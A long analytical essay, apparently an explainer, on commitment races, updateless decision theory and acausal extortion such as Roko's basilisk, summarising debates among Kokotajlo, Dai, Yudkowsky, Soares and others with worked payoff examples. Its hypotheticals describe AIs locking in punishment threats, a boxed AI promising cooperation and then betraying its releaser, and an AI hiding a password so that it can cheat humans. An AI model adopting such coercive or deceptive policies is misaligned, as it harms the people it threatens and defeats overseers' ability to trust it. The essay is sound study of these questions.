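| **Goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose a driver thinks there is a probability p that the other driver has already thrown out his steering wheel. If she throws out hers without looking, she crashes with probability p. Otherwise he sees what she has done and swerves. Her expected payoff is −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p.

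If she looks first and sees that he has committed, she swerves and loses 1. If he has not committed, suppose both swerve and she gets 0. Her expected payoff from looking first is therefore −p. Committing blind has an expected payoff of 1 − 11p, which is higher when p is below 0.1.

Some drivers will therefore crash even if they all estimate p correctly. If everyone looked first, p would be zero and any driver could gain by committing blind. If more than a tenth of drivers committed blind, the rest would do better to look. Looking and committing blind are equally good when each driver commits blind a tenth of the time. Both drivers then do so in 1% of encounters and crash. Each driver loses 0.1 per encounter on average, while two drivers who always looked would lose nothing.

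Drivers who know p become more cautious when a crash is worse. If each lost 1,000 in a crash, the threshold would fall to 0.001, they would crash once in a million encounters, and their average loss would also fall, to 0.001. Misjudging p is a greater danger in this game than higher stakes. If each driver would lose 10 in a crash and both put p at 5%, each expects 0.45 from committing blind and −0.05 from looking, so both commit and crash. An agent in a commitment race has to estimate p before it has learned much about anyone else, when its estimate is most likely to be wrong.

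The threshold also depends on what the driver loses by looking. If she could look first and still throw out her wheel whenever the other driver had kept his, looking would be worth 1 − 2p. That is better than committing blind whenever p is above zero, so she would have no reason to hurry. If she had only an even chance of being able to commit after looking, the threshold would be about 5%. If the other driver always used the delay to commit, forcing her to swerve, it would rise to about 18%.

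Similarity between the drivers, by contrast, favors looking. Suppose she reasons evidentially and the other driver makes the same choice as she does with probability r. Committing blind is worth 1 − 11r and looking is worth −(1 − r), so she should look if r is above 1/6. Two close copies who reason this way would not race each other to commit. The danger is greatest between agents who can predict each other but whose choices are only weakly correlated.

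### Why acausal bargaining sharpens the race

A commitment can influence only those who learn of it. One reader pointed out that a driver can defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains anything by throwing out the wheel. An agent could likewise refuse to find out what a distant agent has committed to.

Kokotajlo thought this worked less well in acausal bargaining. An agent can decline to simulate its counterparty, but it can't stop the counterparty from simulating it. Declining is also much like making a commitment, because the agent binds itself to act on its existing beliefs and hopes that others will notice and adjust their behaviour. The counterparty can do the same, and the two commitments may then conflict.

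In the acausal setting he describes, many others observe an agent's thoughts and act on what they find. The agent can't bluff, because they would see whether its commitment was real. It also can't safely take its time. If they can foresee that it will study their demands before choosing, they can make those demands knowing that it will yield. This is the case in which looking first always leads to swerving. In his view, even thinking about acausal trade is in a sense taking part in it, so an agent can't finish studying the subject before it starts to bargain.

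This argument assumes that observers can predict the agent in detail, so it is more worrying for AI systems that can read or simulate one another than for people.

### Becoming updateless as a mass commitment

An agent can make one commitment at a time, as the driver does, or it can become updateless. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making "a bunch of commitments all at once", because the agent's policy then covers every situation it might meet, including threats from agents it has not yet heard of. He thinks consequentialists have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible, because anything they learn beforehand may force them to yield.

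The policy depends on what the agent believes when it makes the change. In later discussion, Kokotajlo said an updateless agent would still be a bully and a coward. It would threaten agents it had believed likely to give in, and give in to demands it had believed others were already committed to.

The Makers' threat against the Protectors shows how committing too early can go wrong. The Makers gain 10 from each victim who complies and lose 2 whenever they have to punish. Suppose they become updateless while they think half of all victims will comply, so they expect each threat to gain them 4 on average. If they later discover that only 5% comply, each threat loses them 1.4 on average, and an ordinary consequentialist would stop making threats.

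The Makers' policy could have included a rule to stop making threats if most victims refused. But that rule would give victims a reason to refuse, and the Makers expected to benefit from threats, so they had a reason to leave it out. Without it, they must keep threatening and punishing whatever they learn later, even though this harms them and harms their victims much more.

When Kokotajlo first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he later wrote that he was glad he couldn't commit to anything. When a reader asked why, he said he thought every version of updatelessness he knew of would have led him into some disastrous behaviour, though he was not sure and had no clear example. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who might have died if she had been able to make the threat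 binding.

### How long to think before choosing a policy

Kokotajlo credits Wei Dai, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski with describing the acausal version before he did. He first wrote that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2016, then corrected the date to 2009.

In August 2009 Dai and Yudkowsky were discussing games between programs that can read each other's source code. Since it no longer mattered which program moved first in time, Dai suggested that the order of moves depended on who could simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B effectively moves first, because A has to take B's decision as given. Yudkowsky agreed that moving second was a disadvantage in Chicken, but he thought A could always choose to use less computing power. In his view, if a rational agent regretted being able to think more, something was wrong with its decision theory.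 He thought that because both drivers want to move first, this strongly suggested neither would manage it.

Dai replied that choosing to think less might not help, because an opponent who reasons the same way may make the same choice. But an agent does seem to have an advantage if it lacks computing power and its opponent knows this. He asked why Yudkowsky's theory should produce "stupid winners", but Yudkowsky did not accept that it did.

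Garrabrant later approached the problem through mathematical facts. An updateless agent is supposed to choose its policy without using its observations, but it might work out a digit of pi while choosing, and it could hardly ignore the digit after that. Garrabrant proposed letting a version of the agent with severely limited computing power choose the policy. A later version with more power then follows that policy and treats anything the earlier version could not have computed as an observation. He noticed that this happens anyway when an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, so such an agent may become updateless without anyone designing it to.

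Dai had proposed something similar in 2011, and he saw that it would be hard to decide how much computing power the early version should have. If it has too little, its beliefs will be poor and it may make a terrible choice. If it has too much, it will learn about other agents' commitments and lose out in acausal bargaining. When several groups are building AIs, the builders themselves each have an incentive to give their own AI less time to think than would otherwise be best, so that it commits sooner and the others have to adapt to it. Dai called this an arms race and did not know how to avoid it.

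In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski worked out what an agent gains by choosing its policy early. His agent uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly, chooses a policy, then runs the inductor for longer and applies the policy to the results.

One of his test cases is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. With the usual sums of money, an agent that thinks for long enough before deciding can work out what the predictor put in the closed box. It then has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow all of this reasoning but learns that agents of this kind take both, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent that chooses its policy early, by a calculation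 short enough for the predictor to reproduce, can settle on taking only the closed box and receive $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the agent that thinks for longer.

Demski also explained that the earlier an agent chooses its policy, the crazier the possibilities it has to take seriously. He had no principle for finding the right moment. He thought it would be surprising if one existed, but equally surprising if nothing formal could be said about it. He described the resulting policy as "locked-in". A clever policy might keep looking for better ones and copy them, but nothing in the method guarantees this. A commenter on the post wrote that choosing too early could give control of an AI to beings that we do not think exist, while choosing too late could mean missing out on cooperation across the multiverse.

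*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) gave this ordering an informal name, logical time. One calculation is later than another if it depends on the other's result. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, imagines a game in which she does so and loses, and decides against it. The game she actually plays is logically later than the one she imagined. Agents who try to predict each other compete to be later, although in Chicken each would prefer to be earlier.

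Kokotajlo's subjective time is much the same idea. He also claims that the pressure to commit affects any agent that looks only at consequences, whatever formal decision theory it uses.

### Two ideas of fairness

The disasters so far have involved agents trying to exploit each other, but Kokotajlo also gives an example in which neither AI needs to want more than its fair share. Each AI thinks briefly about game theory and commitment races, then changes itself so that it will resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they disagree slightly about what bullying is. The first AI might define it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. Many years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

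Both solutions are rules for choosing a deal based on what each side gets if there is no deal and on the frontier, the set of deals where neither side can gain unless the other loses. The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the deal on the frontier that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Suppose both agents get 0 if they fail to agree. If agent 1 gets u₁, the most that agent 2 can get is u₂ = 1 − u₁². The Nash solution maximises u₁ × (1 − u₁²), which is greatest when 3u₁² = 1, so agent 1 gets about 0.577 and agent 2 gets about 0.667. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 1 for both agents, so they get equal amounts, and solving u = 1 − u² gives each of them about 0.618.

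| Deal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| What each insists on | 0.618 | 0.667 |

If agent 1 believes in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and agent 2 in the Nash solution, no deal satisfies both. Agent 1 demands 0.618, which leaves at most 0.618 for agent 2, but agent 2 demands 0.667. Each regards the other's demand as bullying and has committed to punishing it. If agent 1 had conceded about 0.04, it could have had 0.577 and agent 2 its 0.667. Without a deal agent 1 gets nothing, and a war would leave it even worse off.

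Neither rule is obviously mistaken. Suppose that deals giving agent 2 more than 0.8 become impossible. The Nash solution doesn't change, because it wasn't one of those deals, and its supporters think that losing options nobody was going to choose should make no difference. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about 0.677 for agent 1 and 0.542 for agent 2, because the most agent 2 could get is now lower. Thoughtful people disagree about which response is fairer, so two AIs could too.

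They might also fail to notice the disagreement in time. The two rules choose the same deal whenever the frontier is a straight line. Agents that reflected only briefly before committing might check their ideas of fairness against nothing but simple cases, such as dividing a sum of money that both value in proportion to the amount, and find that they agreed.

The clash occurs only if each agent holds the view that favours it. If they swapped rules, agent 1 would insist on 0.577 and agent 2 on 0.618, and both could get what they wanted with a little to spare. But an agent that chooses a definition of fairness to influence others has some reason to prefer one that suits it.

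Derek Parfit described a similar collision in 1984. You and I are alone on an island, and you have a bomb that could destroy it. You have become someone who always carries out threats, and you use the bomb to make me work for you. I then become someone who always ignores threats, and you stop because you can see that I have changed. One day you forget that I have changed and threaten to blow up the island unless I give you a coconut. I refuse, and we both die. Parfit thought it was rational for me to commit to ignoring threats, but irrational to keep that commitment when doing so would kill us both.

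### Would agents really be so stupid?

A natural objection is that an advanced AI would foresee such an outcome, since people can, and would commit to something better. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh the advantage of committing early against the value of learning more, but argues that the race will still make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, when they may be less wise than the people raising the objection. Even if they are wiser than us, they could make mistakes nobody has thought of yet.

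He compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot of money, which ends the game, or let the pot grow. Together they earn the most by letting it grow for a long time, but each wants to take the money one turn before the other does. Similarly, all the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

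The comparison shows why intelligence alone might not solve the problem, since each player may understand the game perfectly and still take the money early. But it holds only for agents who respond solely to each other's incentives, not for a group that could agree to wait or for agents who refused to reward early commitments.

Another objection is that people seldom make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles, so AIs might not either. Kokotajlo replies that humans can't easily bind themselves, whereas an AI could adopt a "grim trigger", a policy of punishing a single offence for ever, just by altering its code. Others would also find its commitments easier to believe, especially in acausal bargaining, and some AIs would be hard to retaliate against. AIs may care less about reputation, too, if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a sign of weakness. He adds that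 people do make such threats and fight such battles, particularly where no government can stop them, and he wants AIs to be less prone to this than humans.

One reader had seen something similar among people trying hard to be rational. They ended up punishing each other indefinitely because they were coordinating on slightly different principles. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the fairness example better than the steering-wheel one, since they were trying to cooperate.

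Kokotajlo also considers that an AI that fell for the argument to commit before others do might fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it. An AI could be very capable and still have this one weakness, and he suggests looking for other arguments of the same form that might exploit it.

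One commenter argued that raw power matters more than skill in bargaining, because an agent can never extract more with a threat than the harm it threatens. The Makers could threaten the Protectors with a loss of 20, so the Protectors would have had no reason to obey if obeying meant losing more than 20. An agent strong enough to do much more harm would usually be strong enough to take what it wanted. The commenter expected blackmail between superintelligences to matter mainly in acausal trade between universes, and was sceptical that such trade is real.

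Kokotajlo agreed that power might generally be more useful. But agents that can make commitments could still be under pressure to make them while less intelligent, and so take more risk than is good for them as a group. He accepted that on Earth one AI might become so dominant that bargaining hardly mattered. Bargaining could still matter in that AI's dealings with distant agents, if it has any.

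Kokotajlo introduced the post as "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". He was not certain the problem was a big one, but thought it might be, especially if acausal trade turns out to be real. In that case people might build an AI that shared their values, find it fighting other value systems across the multiverse, and wish they had built a paperclip-maximiser instead. For this reason he would not have been surprised if solving bargaining proved even more important than giving AIs the right values. By September 2020 he considered the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about.

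In later discussion he was more hopeful about the outcome, though he still gave the problem high priority. He argued that few agents would start out as pure consequentialists, because evolution and culture leave most minds with defences against exploitation. If many agents have such defences, a bully can expect damaging fights, and committing early to harsh demands becomes less attractive. Yudkowsky has gone further and denied that sane agents would race at all. Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without making much progress, and is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory.

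## The case that an imagined mind has no hold on a human being

Sceptics about acausal extortion base their case on the fact that a person who imagines a distant mind has not inspected its commitments, whereas two superintelligences might be able to inspect each other's. Many sceptics accept that correlated choices can sometimes give an agent a reason to act, but deny that a human's choices are correlated in the necessary way with any distant mind's.

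Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2014 Reddit comment, reproduced in the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Roko's basilisk*. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, also quotes it in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), written for people frightened by the idea. Yudkowsky said he knew of further obstacles to such threats but would not describe them, in case his published reasoning had a flaw. Since nobody else can evaluate those obstacles, the case has to rest on the arguments he published.

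### Punishment cannot change the past

By the time a future AI could punish anyone, the people whose help it wanted will already have helped or not. Punishing them would use up resources and gain nothing, so an AI that follows causal decision theory would leave them alone, whatever they had imagined it doing.

An AI that uses evidential decision theory would probably leave them alone too. It weighs what its choices indicate about the past, but a powerful AI in Earth's future could look up how people behaved. Once it knew, punishing them would give it no new evidence. An AI might still punish them if it followed the policy that looked best before it learned what they did. Yudkowsky doesn't treat the obstacle as decisive, because the theories that let twins cooperate, including his own, can also in principle give an AI a reason to carry out the punishment.

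Such an AI might not arise unless someone designed it. One LessWrong commenter argued that an AI that starts out reasoning causally would not become one by reflecting. It might rewrite itself to keep its side of acausal deals if it saw that it would do better that way. But it would value the rewrite only for its future effects. If it rewrote itself on Monday, it might want the people who predict it on Tuesday to expect punishment, but it would have no reason to punish anyone for what they did on Sunday.

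In April 2026 another LessWrong user replied to this point in a post arguing that extortion may work on humans after all. The user argued that an AI with a policy of punishing exists in more possible worlds, so the policy serves its goals. This gives an AI a reason to punish only if it already judges its policies from outside its own world. A causal AI doesn't, so the user's reply depends on assuming the kind of agent whose existence is in question.

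### A bluff is cheaper than a punishment

Even an AI that could influence people acausally would prefer to have them believe in the punishment without having to carry it out. Yudkowsky compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates because he expects her to cooperate too. He can rule out that she will defect only if he knows a great deal about her.

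Suppose a person has a 40% chance of complying if she thinks the AI will punish refusal, and a 10% chance if she thinks it won't. As before, the AI gains 10 if she complies and loses 2 if it punishes her. The table gives the AI's average payoff.

| The AI's real policy | She can see through a bluff | She cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Punish refusal | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Bluff | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Punishing is better than bluffing by 1.8 against someone who can see through a bluff, but bluffing is better by 1.2 against someone who can't. The AI doesn't have to do anything to bluff, because people who read about it online can frighten themselves before it exists.

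Yudkowsky asked why anyone would make the effort to tell a real threat from a fake one. A person who succeeded would give the AI a reason to make the threat real.

### When punishing pays

Let p₁ be the chance that the victim complies if the AI's real policy is to punish refusal, and p₀ the chance that she complies if it is not. The AI gains G from compliance and pays K to punish. A policy of punishing is worth p₁G − (1 − p₁)K on average, and a policy of not punishing is worth p₀G. Punishing therefore pays only if

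(p₁ − p₀)G > (1 − p₁)K.

The left side is what the AI gains from the extra compliance its policy produces, and the right side is what it expects to lose by carrying out punishments. Only the difference between the two chances counts on the left. Suppose that frightened people comply 90% of the time, whether or not the AI will really punish them. The left side is then zero and the right side is 0.1 × K, so punishing leaves the AI worse off. People's fear gives the AI a reason to punish only if it depends on whether the AI will really do so.

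If the victim can't tell the two policies apart, p₁ equals p₀ and a policy of punishing never benefits the punisher. In the extreme case where everyone complies under either policy, it leaves the punisher no worse off.

Both chances depend on the AI's real policy, not the one the victim imagines. She can imagine an AI as vengeful as she likes, but she would have read the same things about it if the real one were going to be merciful.

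### How much a person would have to know

The gap between p₁ and p₀ depends on how well the victim can detect the AI's policy and on how much she responds to what she detects. Suppose she concludes that the AI punishes with probability q₁ if it really does and q₀ if it doesn't. She complies with probability c if she reaches that conclusion and d if she doesn't. Then

p₁ − p₀ = (q₁ − q₀)(c − d).

Alice has Bob's exact source code, so q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, and her compliance depends on his policy as strongly as it can. If a person's guesses have no connection with the AI, then q₁ = q₀ and the product is zero, however strongly she reacts to her own conclusion. With c = 0.6 and d = 0.1, the gap would be 0.4 for a person who was right 90% of the time about either kind of AI. It would be 0.005 for a person who concluded that the AI punishes in 51% of the cases where it does and 50% of the cases where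 it doesn't.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* makes the same point less formally. Raemon thinks you would need an enormous brain to simulate an AI well enough to make a specific, conditional deal with it, and that a human vaguely imagining a future AI does not count. He would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying. He expects that by then he would also know how to trade productively with minds that don't want to extort him.

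Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, describes a parallel case that involves a promise instead of a threat. Someone has a paperclip-maximising AI in a box and will release it if it promises her half the universe. She doesn't fully understand its code, but it looks like the sort of mind that keeps its word, so she gives it a 50% chance of doing so. That gives her a quarter of the universe on average, which is better than she expects from the next AI, so she lets it out. But she would also have let out any treacherous AI that looked the same to her. Her decision doesn't depend on whether this AI will keep its promise, so the AI has no reason to keep it.

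Even a closer look at an AI's mind might not show a human whether it will cooperate with her. Soares imagines an AI that keeps a password in a part of its mind too obscure for humans to understand. It cooperates with any agent perceptive enough to find the password and betrays the rest. The AI seems trustworthy to a human who understands most of its mind, but an alien superintelligence can see exactly whom it intends to cheat.

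The April 2026 post replies that a human needs to understand only the part of a superintelligence that decides whether to punish. It claims that this part consists of the short argument for punishing, which anyone can follow. If a person and an AI both work through the argument, their conclusions are linked in the way that two calculators' answers to the same problem are.

This is the post's best argument, but it leaves out a step. A calculator displays whatever it computes, whereas an AI can work through an argument for punishing people and then reject it for reasons found elsewhere in its mind. To detect the AI's policy, a person has to know whether it will act on the argument, and she can't learn that from the argument itself. The post partly concedes this by accepting that if an AI guided by logical connections could discard the reasoning, the human would have been mistaken to think it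 sound.

The post also cites the many people who remain disturbed by the basilisk despite reassurance as evidence that the threat works. Their fear may well make them more likely to comply. But if they would be equally afraid of an AI that was never going to punish anyone, their fear raises p₁ and p₀ by the same amount.

### A small dependence might be enough

A commenter on Raemon's post asked why an AI could not reason that punishment slightly increases the probability of cooperation. If cooperation helped to bring the AI into existence, a slight increase might justify the resources that punishment would use.

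The inequality shows that this can happen. Let G be 100 and K be 1, and suppose people comply 31% of the time if the AI punishes and 30% if it doesn't. The AI gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 from the extra compliance and loses 0.69 × 1 = 0.69 by punishing, so punishing benefits it overall. At these rates, that is true whenever G is more than 69 times K.

Nobody knows what the ratio would be. One person's donation would bring the AI forward very little, which keeps G small, but punishing one person might also use very little of a superintelligence's resources. So the sceptic can't rely on punishment using too many resources. The dispute is over whether a human's choice depends slightly on a distant mind's policy or not at all.

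A policy of punishing could also slightly reduce compliance. Roko concluded from his argument that nobody should build an AI of this kind. If people who sensed that an AI was vengeful worked to prevent it, compliance might be 29% if it punished and 30% if it didn't. Punishing would then lose the AI 1 through reduced compliance and another 0.71 through carrying out the punishment. An AI would need some reason to think its policy increased compliance, and people's vague pictures of it do not provide one.

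Some apparent dependence of compliance on punishment would also be no use to an AI that reasons functionally. Suppose that societies that admire revenge raise people who give in to threats and also build vengeful AIs. Compliance would then be higher where AIs punish, but only because both have the same cause. An AI in such a society would not make anyone less compliant by choosing mercy. For p₁ to exceed p₀ in the sense that matters to a functional agent, the human's decision has to follow from the same reasoning that settles the AI's policy.

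The April 2026 post suggests that an AI could reduce its losses by punishing only in a few universes chosen at random. If it punished one refusal in a hundred, its expected loss in the example would fall from 0.69 to about 0.007. But its victims would have to distinguish an AI that punishes 1% of refusals from one that punishes none. If their response also shrank to a hundredth, the AI would gain 0.01 instead of 1, and the ratio of loss to gain would be almost the same as before. Punishing at random therefore helps the AI only against people who react to the severity of a punishment and ignore its probability.

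### Understanding a theory and running on it

In 2014 the magazine Slate said the basilisk was dangerous to anyone who had committed to timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's. One reason to doubt this, given by a commenter on Raemon's post, is that understanding a decision theory, even in great detail, is different from implementing it.

A functional agent's action is the output of a particular calculation. A person who has studied the theory can work out that it recommends ignoring the letter about termites, but what she does when a letter arrives will also depend on how frightened she is, how much money she has and what her friends advise. Someone can likewise learn how a chess program evaluates positions and still play her own moves. A distant mind that works out what the theory recommends has therefore learned little about her.

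This weakens any remaining dependence. Suppose a person could detect a punishing AI well enough to have a gap of 0.4 whenever she acted on the theory. If she acted on it in one decision out of a hundred, and otherwise complied 30% of the time whatever the AI's policy, her overall gap would be 0.004. With G = 100 and K = 1, an AI would gain 0.4 from threatening her and lose about 0.7.

Someone who actually followed such a decision theory might not be in more danger. According to *Roko's basilisk*, nobody has formally shown that any such theory gives in to blackmail, and if one did, that would suggest it was not the best theory available. *Roko's basilisk* recommends credibly committing never to give in. But it also acknowledges that nobody has fully formalised updateless decision theory or solved the problem of defining an outcome free of blackmail, so there is no guarantee that such a theory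 would resist blackmail either.

### Rival minds and Pascal's mugging

A person might accept all of this and still worry that some chance remains. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about this kind of worry. A stranger says he has magical powers and will cause an astronomical amount of suffering unless you give him your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a harm large enough to outweigh your doubts.

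The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile. A traditional reply is that some other god might punish that belief. A similar reply applies to imagined minds. One LessWrong commenter suspected that for every acausal trading partner someone wants to tell you about, there are arbitrarily many others, all wanting different things, that the person would rather you did not consider.

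Let a be the chance that some mind will impose a loss L on you for refusing a demand, and b the chance that some mind will impose the same loss on you for obeying it. If obeying itself carries a loss of c, it is worthwhile only if (a − b)L is greater than c. When a equals b, the threats cancel out, as in the earlier example of two imagined agents. But suppose L is 1,000,000, c is 50, a is 0.11% and b is 0.10%. Your expected loss is then 1,100 if you refuse and 1,050 if you obey, so obeying is better. This objection is therefore conclusive if the difference between a and b is zero, but uncertain if it is merely small. The obstacle to follow-through depends on a difference in the same way.

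The April 2026 post claims that the basilisk is unlike Pascal's mugger because its demands aren't cancelled out by opposite ones. A magician could come from anywhere in an enormous space of possibilities, so each threat has an equally plausible opposite. But the basilisk would be an AI built on this planet, perhaps within a few decades, with a causal connection to the people it threatened.

A powerful AI on Earth is much more likely than a magician, but the threat requires more than a powerful AI. Another LessWrong commenter listed five conditions. Enough information about your brain would have to survive, and the AI would have to think you worth simulating, object to your particular actions, and be willing to punish you when this could no longer achieve anything. The fifth condition is that no other powerful agent has stopped it. The commenter put the overall chance at about one in ten billion,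 give or take a factor of a hundred. Five independent steps with a 1% chance each would give the same figure.

The demands could still conflict if the imagined agents were nearby, because several different AIs might emerge on Earth, and each would want help for itself and not for its competitors. An AI that cared about humanity might object more to people who had hurried dangerous systems into existence than to people who had declined to help. Another user had argued that competing AIs would each have an incentive to punish anyone who obeyed one of the others, so humans would be unable to make an informed choice to comply.

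The post answers that agents able to compete acausally should also be able to cooperate, and would benefit more from cooperating. They might settle on a joint demand, but a human would still have to find out what they had agreed, and she knows no more about an agreement between superintelligences than about the policy of a single one.

By its conclusion, the post has largely abandoned the distinction. It argues that someone who gives the basilisk a probability of 0.1% should give in, because no chance is small enough to ignore when the threatened suffering is bad enough. Pascal's mugger relies on the same reasoning, and a person who accepted it would have to obey whoever described the worst punishment.

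Raemon gives a shorter argument for leaving the subject alone. If acausal trade is risky, thinking about it is dangerous, and if it isn't, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. This leaves out the possibility that the danger is real and some practical action would reduce it, as the 2026 post alleges. But someone who believes this would still need to know which action to take, and she has no more evidence about that than about the threat.

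### What distant agents cannot know about you

Distant agents also know nothing about you in particular. Stuart Armstrong, who devised the threat of the million simulated keepers, argues in *Acausal trade* (2017) that agents with no causal contact have only a statistical picture of each other, perhaps from estimating how often life evolves and running some simulations. If you are unusual, no distant agent knows it, and you can't tell them.

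Armstrong imagines a population of humans with identical values, one of whom will decide what humanity does. By coincidence, you get the job and your way of making decisions has no connection with anyone else's. Distant agents will treat humanity according to what they expect from typical humans, so you can refuse to trade without changing how they behave. Humanity can't plan to exploit this, because a plan to appoint people like you would make such appointments less unusual.

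Unusual agents are therefore less likely to benefit from acausal trade, but they are also under less pressure to take part. The same ignorance makes extortion harder. Suppose one person in a thousand would become 30 percentage points more likely to comply if a distant threatener's policy were real, and nobody else would respond. The threatener can't identify the susceptible person, so it has to adopt a policy for everyone, which raises average compliance by 0.03 percentage points. With G = 100 and K = 1, the threatener gains 0.03 per person and loses about 0.7 if people refuse at the same rate as in the earlier example.

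A future AI on Earth would be in a better position, since it could read what people had written and single out those who had thought about it. Although it could learn a great deal about them this way, the records would give people in the past no information about the AI, so they would not create the dependence that a threat requires.

Armstrong accepts that distant agents might still trade a lot, despite the guesswork, because the number of possible agents might be so large. He expects a shortage of partners to compound, because when fewer agents contribute, each remaining agent benefits less and so contributes less. He also allows that the situation could be different for someone who might be in a simulation, although he thinks unusual agents would not be very informative there either.

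### Finding the right civilisation

Simulations might let distant agents influence someone without knowing who she is. David Matolcsi and Soares debated this possibility in 2024, in a case where the agents wanted to save humanity.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi supposes that humans in some possible future have built a superintelligence that shares their values and have spread through much of the universe. They simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI. If an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds and leaves its humans unharmed, the simulators reward it with ten real planets. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in such a simulation. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. So it should spare humanity if it thinks the chance that it is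 simulated is above one in eleven.

Matolcsi considers this equivalent to an acausal trade between worlds where humans succeed and worlds where they fail. Soares objected that humans in the successful worlds would not know which AI to trade with. One failed world might contain an AI that wants paperclips and another an AI that wants giant gold obelisks. If the humans lacked N yes-or-no facts needed to pick out our AI, they would face 2ᴺ candidates. If N were 20, there would be about a million candidates, and offering each one ten planets would take more than ten million planets.

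He compared the problem to a gas that has spread out from one corner of a chamber. A plausible arrangement of its particles today is easy to describe, but it is much harder to describe only the arrangements that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, the survivors could easily simulate a plausible doomed civilisation, but they would struggle to concentrate on the ones that physics had actually produced. Soares thought an AI should reduce its estimate that it was simulated by the same factor of 2ᴺ.

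Matolcsi replied that the simulated AI doesn't have to resemble the real one. Suppose God tells a paperclip-maker and a corkscrew-maker that they are the only two AIs and that one is in a simulation. The simulated AI will receive ten planets if it gives up one, while the real AI will receive nothing in return. Neither AI knows which it is, so Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet, even though the simulators had never tried to copy the real AI.

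He also denied that the AI should apply Soares's reduction. Suppose humans succeed in half of all worlds, and in each of those worlds they run two simulations in which an AI takes over. For every real AI there are two simulated ones, so an AI that knows only this should put its chance of being simulated at two-thirds. It may notice that its planet has a certain gravity and that its makers have two eyes. If it can't tell whether such details are more common in real worlds or simulated ones, they are equally surprising on both hypotheses and should not change its estimate.

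Soares answered that an AI has to assume that its observations have a simple explanation. Explaining them as part of a real world takes only the laws of physics and the AI's place in that world's history, while explaining them as a simulation also takes the information that picks it out from the others the simulators might have run. But he admitted that one step in his argument was wobbly, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should weigh hypotheses it can't calculate. Both men offered to bet $100 on the verdict of outside judges.

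Soares's objection is strong when the distant agents have to reward one particular AI. Matolcsi's case needs only an AI that is unsure where it is, and Soares's answer to that depends on the step he was unsure about. If Matolcsi is right, Armstrong's point about ignorance offers less protection than it seems to. A distant mind could influence agents it had never identified, but only if they took seriously that they might be in its simulations. If a human were influenced this way, it would be lock-in by captured belief.

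Rivals could interfere here as well. In a reply to Matolcsi, Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that AIs which had conquered their worlds could run simulations too. Suppose humans succeed in one world out of a hundred and run 1,000 simulations, while the AIs in the other 99 worlds run 1,000 each. Only about 1% of the AIs facing the choice would then be in a simulation run by humans, well below one in eleven.

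Matolcsi replied that the expensive part is paying the simulated AIs. If the conquering AIs pay nothing, choices made in their simulations have no consequences, so an AI can ignore those simulations. Across the hundred worlds, sparing humanity then earns 10,000 planets in the human simulations and gives up 99 in the real worlds. To cancel that advantage, the conquering AIs would have to pay their 99,000 simulated AIs about a tenth of a planet each for not sparing humanity. Each conquering AI would spend about 100 planets to avoid giving up one. Whether a rival mind cancels an offer therefore depends on how much the rival is willing to spend, not just on whether someone can imagine it.

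The scheme also requires the AI to predict what the successful humans would do. Wei Dai doubted that people today could commit their descendants to anything. He compared such a promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever became rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought that a rich adult might keep the promise if it cost him only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai was not persuaded, because future people who wanted to turn every resource into something valuable might see even that fraction as a serious loss.

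### Where the reassurance stops

Most of the obstacles sceptics raise are human limitations. A human can't read a superintelligence's code, tell whether its threats are bluffs or make her own decisions by running a formal theory. An advanced AI might be able to do all three, and the gap between p₁ and p₀ could then be large. If a threat raised an AI's chance of complying from 10% to 90%, with G = 100 and K = 1, the threatener would on average gain 80 and lose 0.1.

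Dai raised this in reply to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. He agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what would happen once people developed advanced AI, whether or not it shared their values. The argument from human ignorance would no longer apply. An AI acting faithfully for humanity could give up things humans valued in response to a threat that no human could have detected. He thought fully understanding the issue would require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from superintelligence.

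## The case for reasoning about many agents at once

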